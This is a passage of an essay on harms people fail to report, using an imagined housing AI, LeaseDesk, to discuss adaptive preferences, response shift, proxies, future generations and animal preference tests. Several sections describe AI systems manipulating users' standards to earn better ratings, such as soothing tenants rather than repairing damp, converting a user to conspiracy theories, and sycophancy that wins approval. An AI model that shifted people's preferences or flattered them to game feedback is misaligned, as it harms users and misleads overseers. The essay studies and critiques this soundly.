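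### The objection from philosophers of disability

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that calling a preference adaptive gives outsiders an excuse to ignore what someone sincerely tells them. She defends disabled people who say they are happy and value being disabled, and argues that dismissing them is often a testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Dismissing them can also be circular, because on Nussbaum's account nobody can call a preference for a disabled life adaptive without first assuming that such a life is worse. The same reasoning could explain away the happiness of gay people, whose lives most people in the 1950s thought were obviously worse.

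A review of 39 studies, *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, shows how easily people's preferences get labelled adaptive. Adults with Down syndrome rated their own lives higher than other people did on their behalf. The review suggests that they may have had too few experiences to compare their lives with, but their caregivers might equally have been wrong.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, accepts part of Barnes's argument. He thinks we should normally believe people who say they value being disabled. Their experience is weaker evidence that they would have been no better off without the disability, because many have never lived without it. The testimony is also mixed, since some people with painful conditions say they are happy overall but hate the condition itself.

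Marsh then argues that everyone adapts, so anyone who uses adaptation to dismiss disabled people's happiness should doubt their own happiness just as much. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion. He argues that the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences both rule out blanket claims that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

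Northgate should therefore believe Irene if she says she is content. The damp may still be harmful, and a doctor and someone with a moisture meter can check that without assuming anything about whether her life is going well. Her case also differs from those Barnes defends. Barnes distrusts preferences that result from other people's wrongdoing, such as a kidnap victim's wish to stay, and Irene got used to the damp because Northgate neglected it.

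### How far people adapt

The "disability paradox" is the best-known evidence that outsiders misjudge other people's lives. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* reports that pain and fatigue were common among those who were more negative.

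Patients tend to rate their own condition as less bad than the public does. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the public rated life on kidney dialysis at about 0.39, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, while dialysis patients rated it at about 0.56.

When healthy people imagine a disability, they concentrate on what it would change, forget what would stay the same, and underestimate how far people adapt. This helps explain why patients rate their quality of life higher than healthy people expect. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, research suggests that differences in how patients use the rating scale aren't the main explanation. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS, offers another explanation, arguing that people asked about their quality of life describe the good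 things they still experience, without weighing them against the bad or comparing the present with life before the illness.

A single round of interviews can't show how much somebody's life has changed. Panel studies are better suited to this because they question the same people every year. Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British panels to follow 951 people before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little over the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), who also used the British panel, estimated that people recovered roughly 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was.

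These results don't contradict Albrecht and Devlieger, because a person's life can be good and still be worse than it was. But the results make it risky to assume that someone who has stopped complaining is no longer suffering. Disability and damp are very different, so Northgate can't apply the percentages to damp.

### When the standard changes but the damp does not

Suppose Irene rated the damp 8 out of 10 in her first winter and rates it 4 now. LeaseDesk's developer might take credit for the improvement even if the wall is just as wet. Medical researchers call this problem response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in people's answers that is not fully explained by a change in the thing being measured.

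They describe three ways it can happen. People may recalibrate the scale. Someone who rates back pain at 5 out of 10 might rate the same pain at 3 after the worse pain of a kidney stone. People may also change their priorities. For example, friendships may matter more to them than fitness after a car crash. Or they may interpret the question differently, for instance by starting to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

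A simple check is to ask Irene to rate her first winter again, using her present standard. If she now gives it a 4, then

- change in the damp = rating now − new rating of the first winter = 4 − 4 = 0
- change in her standard = original rating − new rating of the first winter = 8 − 4 = 4

This depends on her memory, which may be influenced by what she thinks should have happened. If Northgate has painted the wall and told her the problem is solved, she might remember the first winter as worse than it was. The check also can't show whether she suffers less or only uses smaller numbers. If she does suffer less, part of the harm is gone, though her grandson still breathes the same air.

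Correcting for response shift can change a study's findings. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, reviewed 173 studies that looked for response shift. Of the 89 studies with enough information, 69% had at least one result whose size, statistical significance or practical implication changed after the correction. In one study of adolescents, an apparent decline in mood became an improvement. The correction changed a decision, such as whether a treatment works, in only 8% of the studies, but few of them had examined decisions.

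### Systems that change the standard

LeaseDesk could cause such a shift itself. If it keeps telling tenants that some damp is normal in an old building, they may come to agree and then judge LeaseDesk by this lower standard.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, R, that scores each step of what happens. Carroll and colleagues use a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including tastes, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Over H steps, a developer could add up the scores in at least three ways:

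- Initial reward: Σ R_θ₀(step t), which judges every step by the person's standard at the start.
- Real-time reward: Σ R_θₜ(step t), which judges each step by the standard at the time.
- Final reward: Σ R_θ_H(step t), which judges every step by the standard at the end.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and rates the first step −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later step +100. The ratings he gives at each step add up to +100 after three steps, so a system that maximises real-time reward will convert him.

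The same conflict can arise over a damp flat. Suppose LeaseDesk can either order a repair or send soothing messages. By the tenant's original standard, a damp month scores −5 and a dry month 0. The repair takes one month, which scores −10 by any standard because of the builders. The messages take a month to work, and then damp months score 0 as well. The totals over a year are:

| Standard that counts | Repair | Messages | Better choice |
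|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's at the start | −10 | −60 | Repair |
| The tenant's in each month | −10 | −5 | Messages |
| The tenant's at the end | −10 | 0 | Messages |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble the second row, and that ordinary RLHF can resemble the third, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. Hindsight feedback also relies on the person's later standard. Using that standard matters little when someone buys a television, because the customer's needs stay the same, but a tenant's view of damp may change within a year.

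Always using the original standard doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so a system that served his original ambition would make him miserable. The original standard may also already reflect adaptation. If LeaseDesk's first contact with Irene came after she had stopped minding the damp, the repair would score −10 and doing nothing would score 0. If a holiday in a dry house then made her start complaining again, LeaseDesk would have an incentive to persuade her to accept the damp again.

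Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. If it plans only one month ahead, the messages score higher than the repair, even by the tenant's original standard. If it plans further ahead, it takes the harm from the damp into account, but it also has more time to benefit from changing people's minds. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two possible standards and a permanent change from one to the other. If the new standard allows a higher average score in the long run, a system that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead.

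They compare eight objectives and find problems with each. One uses the standards that people would have developed without the system. This might protect a new tenant from LeaseDesk's messages, but not Irene, if she would have got used to the damp anyway. Their most cautious proposal allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. In the damp flat, doing nothing scores −60 by the original standard and 0 by the adapted one. The repair fails this test because it scores −10 by the adapted standard, while the messages pass because they are no worse than doing nothing by either. With a rent reduction worth 10 points, the repair would score 0 by both standards, and the rule would select it over the messages.

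The numbers alone can't show whether a change of mind is good. If the problem were a harmless creak in the floor instead of damp, the table could stay the same, but the soothing messages would be sensible advice. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with alternative stories for Bob's case. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs some independent view of what is bad for people, such as Nussbaum's list.

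The model also assumes that the developer knows people's standards and how they change. In later experiments on feedback gaming by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a language model changed what simulated users wanted during one conversation, but the experiments did not track real people's standards over months or years.

### Hearing from people who have adapted

Anchoring vignettes, which ask respondents to rate an imaginary person's situation, can help detect a changed standard. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues (2004) used them to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the same imaginary people.

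Northgate could describe Maria, who has black mould across her bedroom wall, and ask tenants to rate how bad her room and their own are. If Irene gives both rooms a 4, and other tenants give Maria's an 8, Irene's room probably deserves an 8 too. This works only if Irene judges herself and Maria by the same standard. If she gives Maria's room an 8 because she thinks no young mother should have to live like that, but gives her own a 4 because she expects less for herself, the correction will make her room look half as bad as Maria's even if the two are equally bad.

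Vignettes may be more useful for monitoring LeaseDesk. Northgate could ask tenants to rate Maria's room every year and compare those who received LeaseDesk's new messages with a random holdout group. If the average rating fell from 8 to 6 among tenants who received the messages and stayed at 8 in the holdout group, the messages would be lowering people's standards.

Northgate could also ask people who have lived both with and without damp. Tenants who chose to leave damp flats probably minded the damp more than those who stayed, so the comparison would be fairer if chance decided who got a dry flat. If Northgate can afford to repair only 20 of 60 equally damp flats this year, it could choose them by lot and question all 60 households before and after the repairs. If tenants in the repaired flats then say they hadn't realised how bad the damp was, that would be good evidence of adaptation.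 But their views may also reflect the disruption of the repair or the novelty of a dry room, so Northgate should ask again a year later.

Informed endorsement means asking whether people still accept a situation, or a change in their own views, once they know how it came about. Northgate could show Irene the moisture readings, tell her what a repair would involve and promise that complaining won't affect her lease. If she still preferred to be left alone, her choice would deserve much more weight than her silence. But LeaseDesk shouldn't ask her itself, since it could shape this answer too. A change that a tenant endorses both before and after it happens is safer than one she endorses only afterwards.

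The most dependable remedy for Irene is a minimum standard that applies whether or not anyone complains. Northgate could inspect every flat each winter and repair any wall above a fixed moisture level. This would protect her grandson too, and nobody would have to decide whether Irene has an adaptive preference. However, a fixed standard covers only problems that somebody thought to include. Robeyns notes that a group with low expectations may leave important things off a list it helps to write. If an AI system dealt with most of a country's tenants, it could gradually lower the expectations behind the standard.

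A minimum standard should normally guarantee Irene an offer rather than force her to accept it. She might reasonably refuse a month of building work if she lived alone and planned to move out in spring. Her refusal carries less weight while her grandson sleeps in the same flat, and would carry none if the damp were spreading to the neighbours.

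## People harmed without knowing it

Irene knows her wall is wet, even if she no longer minds. Other people don't file a report because they don't know anything has happened to them, and some philosophers doubt that all of them have been harmed.

### Whether an unnoticed event can be bad for someone

In *Death*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) thinks that a man is harmed when his friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, even if he never suffers as a result. This contradicts the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel's reason is that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is already bad for us, so its badness can't consist merely in the unhappiness of discovering it. He concludes that the betrayal is bad for the man whether or not he ever finds out.

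Nagel also imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he doesn't mind his condition. We pity him even though we don't pity babies for being like this, so his present state alone can't explain our pity. Nagel argues that we pity him because of the person he was and the life he could be living now.

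The main reply is the experience requirement, the principle that something can harm a being only if it affects what that being's experiences are like. Bramble uses it to defend the pleasure theory in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* (2021) argues for this kind of view from the premise that all sentient beings, and only they, have well-being. If things outside experience could affect well-being, it would be puzzling that a car, which has no experiences, cannot be well or badly off. One answer is that cars have no desires either, and that the world can frustrate a person's desire without the person finding out.

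A defender of the experience requirement can accept that the betrayed man would be right to be upset. Someone who learns that a stranger once tried to poison her and failed has good reason to be upset, though the attempt did her no harm. Distress at a betrayal may likewise show only that the friends did wrong. The brain injury doesn't refute the requirement either, because it changed every experience the injured man had afterward.

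The two sides can agree about most harms from AI systems, because the requirement concerns what people feel, and people can feel the effects of an event they know nothing about. Amira may spend months on a friend's sofa without learning why, and both sides would count those months as harm. The dispute matters only when the person's experience doesn't change, for example if Northgate's staff laughed at LeaseDesk's summaries of Tomas's messages and he never felt any effect. Northgate can forbid such mockery as disrespectful without settling whether it harms him.

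### Four kinds of unawareness

| What the person doesn't know | Example | What she would say today |
|---|---|---|
| The event | LeaseDesk scores her as a poor risk and tells her that the flat has gone | "I was too late" |
| Its cause | LeaseDesk rejects Amira because of another woman's eviction record | "I didn't get the flat" |
| Her own condition | LeaseDesk postpones a boiler repair, and carbon monoxide makes her tired and confused | "I'm sleeping badly" |
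| Effects still to come | A contractor whom LeaseDesk sent drills into an asbestos ceiling | "The drilling was noisy" |

Amira can at least report her loss, and an investigator can then look for the cause. The woman who thinks the flat has gone doesn't know that anyone screened her, so she won't complain. If LeaseDesk does this mainly to one group, tests that look for over-represented groups among complaints won't flag it.

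Carbon monoxide poisoning is hard for tenants to report because it impairs the judgement they need to notice it. Cancers caused by asbestos usually appear decades after exposure, when people may not connect them with an afternoon spent drilling into it.

### Chatbot users who approve of what may harm them

A chatbot can also affect a person's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

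Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, published the rates of severe cases in a summary of the study.

| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or gives invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
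| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was found in less than 1% of those about software development.

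One model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that called every moderate case severe would still pass.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those with false beliefs kept believing them. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it immediately. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since people who regret something later may never return to the chat to say so. But a transcript can't confirm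 that users did what they described.

To learn what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of any of the three types | Above average |
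| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user adopted a value judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | Well below average |

People who had adopted false beliefs gave high ratings, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the problem. A developer who used these ratings as harm reports would conclude that the conversations had gone unusually well.

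The low ratings from people who had acted are less informative than they look. The signs that someone had acted often included expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret tend to give poor ratings. The study can't show how people rate advice they followed and never regretted, or regretted without saying so.

Ratings can also mislead because few people give them. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 users are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, there will be 12 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down, or 75% positive. If flattery makes satisfied users twice as likely to leave a rating, there will be 24 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down, or 86%, even though the number of satisfied users hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the people who leave ratings may be unrepresentative. The researchers also can't know how the same users would have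 rated a different answer.

Cheng and colleagues avoided these problems in their experiments by controlling who received flattering answers and asking every participant for a rating. Participants who received flattery became more convinced that they were in the right, and they trusted the model more. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also cites research showing that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy.

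### Reports from relatives

If people can't see what is happening to them, somebody close to them might. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that a support group had collected through its website. In 95, people described their own experience. The other 90 came from proxy reporters, who report harm on behalf of someone else and were mostly relatives or partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience recorded what each account mentioned.

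| What the account mentioned | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Encouragement of harm by the chatbot | 21.1% | 1.1% |

The gap was 53.9 percentage points for isolation and 37.9 for loss of insight (failing to recognise that one is ill). Proxies mentioned loss of insight and most delusional themes more often. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people with delusions may be less able to recognise or report them, or that proxies may write in about more severe or conspicuous cases.

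Both explanations are plausible, and the data can't distinguish between them because the two sets of accounts concern different people. The first-hand reporters may have been further along in recovery. Eight of them described having recovered, compared with none of the people in the second-hand accounts, and fewer had ongoing symptoms. The questions may also partly explain the gap in reported isolation. The proxies' form asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and people tend to mention more when prompted.

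Proxies rarely mentioned that a chatbot had encouraged harm, perhaps because they hadn't read the conversations. But four of them described a suicide, which the person who died could not have reported.

Morrin and colleagues warn that their findings don't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Nobody verified the accounts, and they came from people who had chosen to report harm. More than half of the first-hand reporters mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so some might have become ill anyway.

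### When proxies are accurate

Medical researchers can test proxies more directly by asking a patient and a relative about the same illness. In 2002, Kommer Sneeuw and colleagues reviewed 23 such studies. Proxies agreed with patients fairly well about physical matters, such as how far the patient could walk, and less well about mood and social life. They also tended to report slightly more problems than the patients did.

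Proxies are better at noticing that something is wrong than at judging how bad it is. In a study of seriously ill hospital patients by Norman Desbiens and Nancy Mueller-Rizner (2000), proxies correctly judged whether the patient was in pain about 74% of the time, but judged its severity correctly only 53% of the time. Proxies also make mistakes about what treatment a patient would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies of such predictions and found that proxies were right 68% of the time.

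A proxy's own state may also affect their ratings. Studies of dementia have found that depressed or overburdened carers tend to rate the patient's quality of life lower. But a disagreement between patient and carer doesn't show who is mistaken. The patient may not realise how much she has forgotten, and an exhausted carer may underestimate how much the patient still enjoys.

A form for people reporting harm on someone else's behalf should ask what they have seen, such as missed work, sleepless nights or large payments. Questions about feelings should go to the affected person whenever that person can answer them.

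### Ways to find unnoticed harm

Telling people what happened works best when they can check the information themselves. If Amira's rejection email gave the date of the eviction and the year of birth on the record, she could spot the mistake in seconds, and the other woman's name could stay private. A line saying only that an automated system had helped with the decision would be almost useless to her. Suppose including those details raised the share of wrongly rejected applicants who complain from 30% to 80%. Northgate would hear from 48 of the 60 instead of 18.

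Notices are much less promising for people who have lost insight into their condition. Some of the severe cases in the Claude study involved users who believed that intelligence services were watching them. If these users were told that software had flagged their conversations, they might take it as proof that they were being watched.

Asking again later can help when people regain insight or an effect takes time to appear, as hindsight feedback did with purchases. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found flattering behaviour in 25% of conversations where people sought relationship guidance, but the transcripts couldn't show what those people did next. The company suggests interviewing users afterwards. Interviews would probably identify people who regretted messaging an ex-partner. They would miss people who still hold a false belief, and the people harmed most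 may be the least likely to reply. For asbestos, Northgate would do better to keep a list of who lived in the flat, so that a doctor could contact them decades later.

Proxy reports reach some of the people that notices and interviews miss, but they depend on someone being close enough to notice the harm. A chatbot user who has cut off friends and family may have nobody left to file one. Some proxies also have interests of their own. If a chatbot advised a woman to leave her husband, he might sincerely believe that it had manipulated her, even if she had good reasons to leave. A proxy report should usually prompt a review rather than count as proof of harm. The reviewer should hear from the woman herself and shouldn't show her conversations to her husband.

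Outside audits are the best way to uncover harm that victims can't detect themselves. In 2012, the Urban Institute ran more than 8,000 tests of housing discrimination for the American government, sending pairs of equally qualified people, one white and one from a minority, to ask about the same advertised homes. Agents mentioned roughly 11% fewer available homes to Black renters than to white renters. A renter acting alone could hardly have noticed this without knowing what the agent had told somebody else. An auditor could send LeaseDesk similar pairs of enquiries. For chatbots, testers can pose as users with persecutory beliefs and see whether the model affirms those beliefs, though this tests only the model's behaviour, not its effect on a vulnerable person.

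An audit measures how often a system fails, but it doesn't identify the people already harmed. If the auditor finds that LeaseDesk confuses eviction records, Northgate should recheck all 1,500 past rejections and write to the 60 people affected. Amira would have lost the flat by then, but she could challenge the record before another landlord used it.

### The charge of paternalism

All of these methods may lead an outsider to tell a contented adult that a system has harmed them. Critics consider this paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Disabled people have good reason to object when others override their testimony, and chatbot users could make a similar complaint.

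Some evidence supports the critics. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but many said it understood them best, so they may have known what they were choosing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who valued ChatGPT's validation as a form of therapy, although about 9% of the discussions it analysed raised serious concerns.

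Researchers may also see disempowerment where there is little to worry about. In one of Sharma and colleagues' test cases, an overwhelmed person who hasn't eaten by one o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Two answers both recommend eating first, but the researchers present the one that gives firm orders as supporting disempowerment and the one that hands the decision back as avoiding it. Yet the person asked for a decision, and refusing to give one because they ought to make it themselves is also paternalistic.

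The best reply comes from Mill, who opposed paternalism. In *On Liberty*, he describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should normally warn him and let him decide, but not if he is delirious or too absorbed to think clearly.

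In most cases of unnoticed harm, telling people about it serves their own aims. Amira wants a flat, and telling her about the false record helps her get one. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him presumably wants to know whether they are, so an honest answer helps him too. Measuring how often a chatbot confirms such beliefs doesn't restrict him, but closing his account would, and that needs a much stronger reason, such as an immediate danger to his life.

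The reply is weaker when someone would rather not know. Most people at risk of inheriting Huntington's disease, which is incurable, decide against the genetic test that would tell them whether they will develop it. Similarly, a user who believes he is a prophet may not want anyone to examine the idea. A developer can still train its model not to confirm his claim, because his freedom to believe it doesn't entitle him to a chatbot's agreement. Beyond that, the developer should leave him alone unless he is in danger or endangers someone else.

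## Future people and animals

Relatives can sometimes report a harm that the victim hasn't noticed, but hardly anyone files reports for future people or most animals. A rule that counts only filed reports therefore gives these groups almost no weight.

Suppose mice get into a Northgate building. LeaseDesk can order poison, which ends the tenants' complaints within a week but kills the mice slowly by internal bleeding, or it can send a builder to seal the holes, which takes a month. It can also postpone waterproofing the foundations, which would keep rents down today but leave the flats damp from about 2090. Training that penalises LeaseDesk for each report will lead it to favour the poison and the delay.

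Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate doesn't help here, because both are zero and 0/0 is undefined. The tenants of 2090 don't exist yet, and by the time they can complain, LeaseDesk's decision will be more than 60 years old. The mice exist now and react to what happens to them, so somebody could study their behaviour, but they can't report harm themselves. Mice in a wall also have nobody to report for them, as an owner might for a dog.

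### Why future people may have no complaint

Even if Northgate could somehow read the reports of 2090, they might not establish any harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and it is now known as the non-identity problem. In his main example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out, a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The argument runs as follows:

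1. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If their parents had conceived at another time, they would very probably have had a different child.
2. A large policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, practically nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation.
3. The people who live after the resources run out have hard lives that are still worth living.
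4. Without depletion they would never have existed, so depletion did not make them worse off.
5. If a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for somebody, depletion was not wrong.

Parfit thought the conclusion was clearly false, because such a great fall in the quality of life must count against depletion.

LeaseDesk influences who lives next door to whom and so, over decades, which children are born. Suppose Nadia, a tenant in 2090, has asthma because of the damp, and her grandparents met only because low rents brought them to the building. The counterfactual account needs a value for her life without the delay, but she would never have been born if the delay hadn't happened. Some philosophers think there is no such value, while others would compare her life with non-existence and conclude that the delay benefited her.

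Many harms to future people don't raise the non-identity problem. If LeaseDesk leaves broken glass in a yard and a child from across town cuts herself on it in ten years, clearing the glass probably wouldn't have changed when her parents conceived her. She can make an ordinary complaint that the glass harmed her, although only years after it was left there. The problem matters most for decisions that reshape many lives over a long time, which an AI system could make if it managed housing for a whole country.

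### Replies to the non-identity problem

The replies are easier to compare with some invented numbers for the people living in Northgate's buildings in 2090.

| Decision today | People | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof the foundations | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 |
| Postpone it | 1,000 different people | 50 | 50,000 |
| Postpone it and build more flats | 2,000 different people | 45 | 90,000 |

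A few philosophers accept that postponing wrongs nobody. David Boonin argues that we think otherwise because low well-being usually shows that somebody has been made worse off, and we forget that it doesn't in these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people who clearly distinguish low well-being from being made worse off still think depletion is wrong.

A more popular reply is that an outcome can be worse for impersonal reasons, without being worse for anyone in particular. If only the total matters, waterproofing is better than postponing by 30,000, but building more damp flats is better than either. By the same arithmetic, a vast enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, happier one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Using the average avoids this, but it implies that a couple should not have a very happy child if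 everyone else is even happier. A narrower principle applies only where one person takes the place of another. Under it, waterproofing is better than postponing, but the extra flats can't be compared with either.

Another reply is that a person is harmed if their life is below some threshold. If 60 is the minimum for a decent life, everyone at 50 has been harmed, even though none of them could have been better off. Nadia's report would then be valid, because she would only have to show that her bedroom falls below the standard. However, somebody has to set the threshold, and a fall from 95 to 80 would not count as harm. Critics also doubt that a person whose life has gone as well as it could has suffered any harm that matters morally.

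Perhaps a choice can wrong people without harming them. In an example from James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his rights. Nadia might similarly have a right to a dry home. Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect waive such a right, much as we assume that an unconscious patient would agree to heart surgery. The appeal to rights may also imply that a couple in slavery wrong their child by having a child they know will be a slave, yet it seems wrong to blame them. One answer is that the wrong lies in exploitation. That fits Northgate's tenants, who would save rent at Nadia's expense, but not carelessness that benefits nobody.

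Each of these replies has problems, but Northgate doesn't have to choose one to judge LeaseDesk. It can ask how damp the flats will be for whoever lives there in 2090. Some philosophers similarly say that depletion is worse for "the people of the future", whoever they turn out to be. Parfit objected that this description doesn't explain why depletion is wrong. His objection is fair against a moral theory, but an evaluation target only has to rank the options sensibly. Ranking them is harder when they also change how many people there will be.

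### People who speak for the future

Future people can't report harm themselves, so someone alive today has to speak for them. *Present generation's negotiators realize their interests at the cost of future generations* states its main finding in its title, and several governments have tried appointing someone to represent future generations.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The Commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider long-term effects and makes recommendations, but cannot overturn their decisions. A public body must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to meet its goals. The best-known dispute was over a £1.4 billion relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport, which the first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed. A public inquiry supported the road, but the First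 Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage. Howe's opposition may have influenced his decision, though the reasons he gave could have been enough without it.

The central idea of Future Design, a movement in Japan, is to have "imaginary future persons" act as proxies for people who cannot yet express their preferences, according to *The promise of future design*. Researchers at Kochi University of Technology tested this in 2014 with 180 students, in 12 chains of five groups. Each group of three had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and divide the one they chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Each time a group took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group in the chain.

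In seven of the chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, although this person's pay still came out of the group's money.

| | Without a stand-in | With a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that took the smaller sum | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Ordinary members who ended up favouring it | 21 of 75 (28%) | 36 of 67 (54%) |
| Stand-ins who ended up favouring it | – | 23 of 33 (70%) |

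The stand-ins seem to have persuaded other people, which is encouraging. The effect came mainly from groups with at least one member who scored as less generous on a separate questionnaire. About half the groups whose three members all scored as generous took the smaller sum, with or without a stand-in. The 60 groups were not fully independent, since each could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The researchers also warn that Japanese students may have been trying to please the professors who gave them the role. Even so, ten of the 33 stand-ins ended up favouring the larger sum for their own group.

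*Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism* (2017) tested the game in Bangladesh, where rural groups tended to make the sustainable choice more often than urban ones. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023) had each group first play the next generation and say what it wanted from the present one, then make its own decision.

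These experiments measure whether a stand-in changes a decision. They don't test whether the stand-in judges people's needs accurately, because everyone knew that the next group would like more money. Real stand-ins have to guess what people will need, and even well-meaning ones can guess wrong. In 1960, one might have asked for asbestos ceilings because they resist fire.

Northgate could test its stand-ins by asking them what next year's new tenants will complain about, then comparing their predictions with the actual complaints. A stand-in who predicts badly over one year probably shouldn't speak for people in 2090, but predicting well would prove little about such a distant date. It is safer to limit stand-ins to needs that change slowly. People in 2090 will almost certainly want dry walls, but nobody knows whether they will want parking spaces.

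### How animals can correct a stand-in

Behaviour can show that a human stand-in is wrong about an animal. The simplest method is a choice test, in which an animal picks between two options, such as two kinds of floor. This shows which option the animal prefers, but not how strongly. To measure the strength of the preference, researchers make the animal work for what it wants.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, applied this method to a dispute about fur farms. Opponents said that small cages frustrated mink, which in the wild patrol long territories and swim. Defenders said that good health and successful breeding showed the animals had adapted. The team's manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes how 16 mink each lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments. Six held a shallow pool, a raised platform, new objects,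 a second nest, toys or a tunnel, and the seventh was empty. Each week the researchers changed the weight added to the doors, which ranged from zero to 1.25 kilograms.

One of their measures was the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in visits / percentage change in cost

If an animal visits almost as often when a door is made heavier, it treats what is behind the door as a necessity. Mink's demand for the pool was the least elastic. They also pushed heavier doors to reach the pool than to reach anything else, and spent the most total effort on it.

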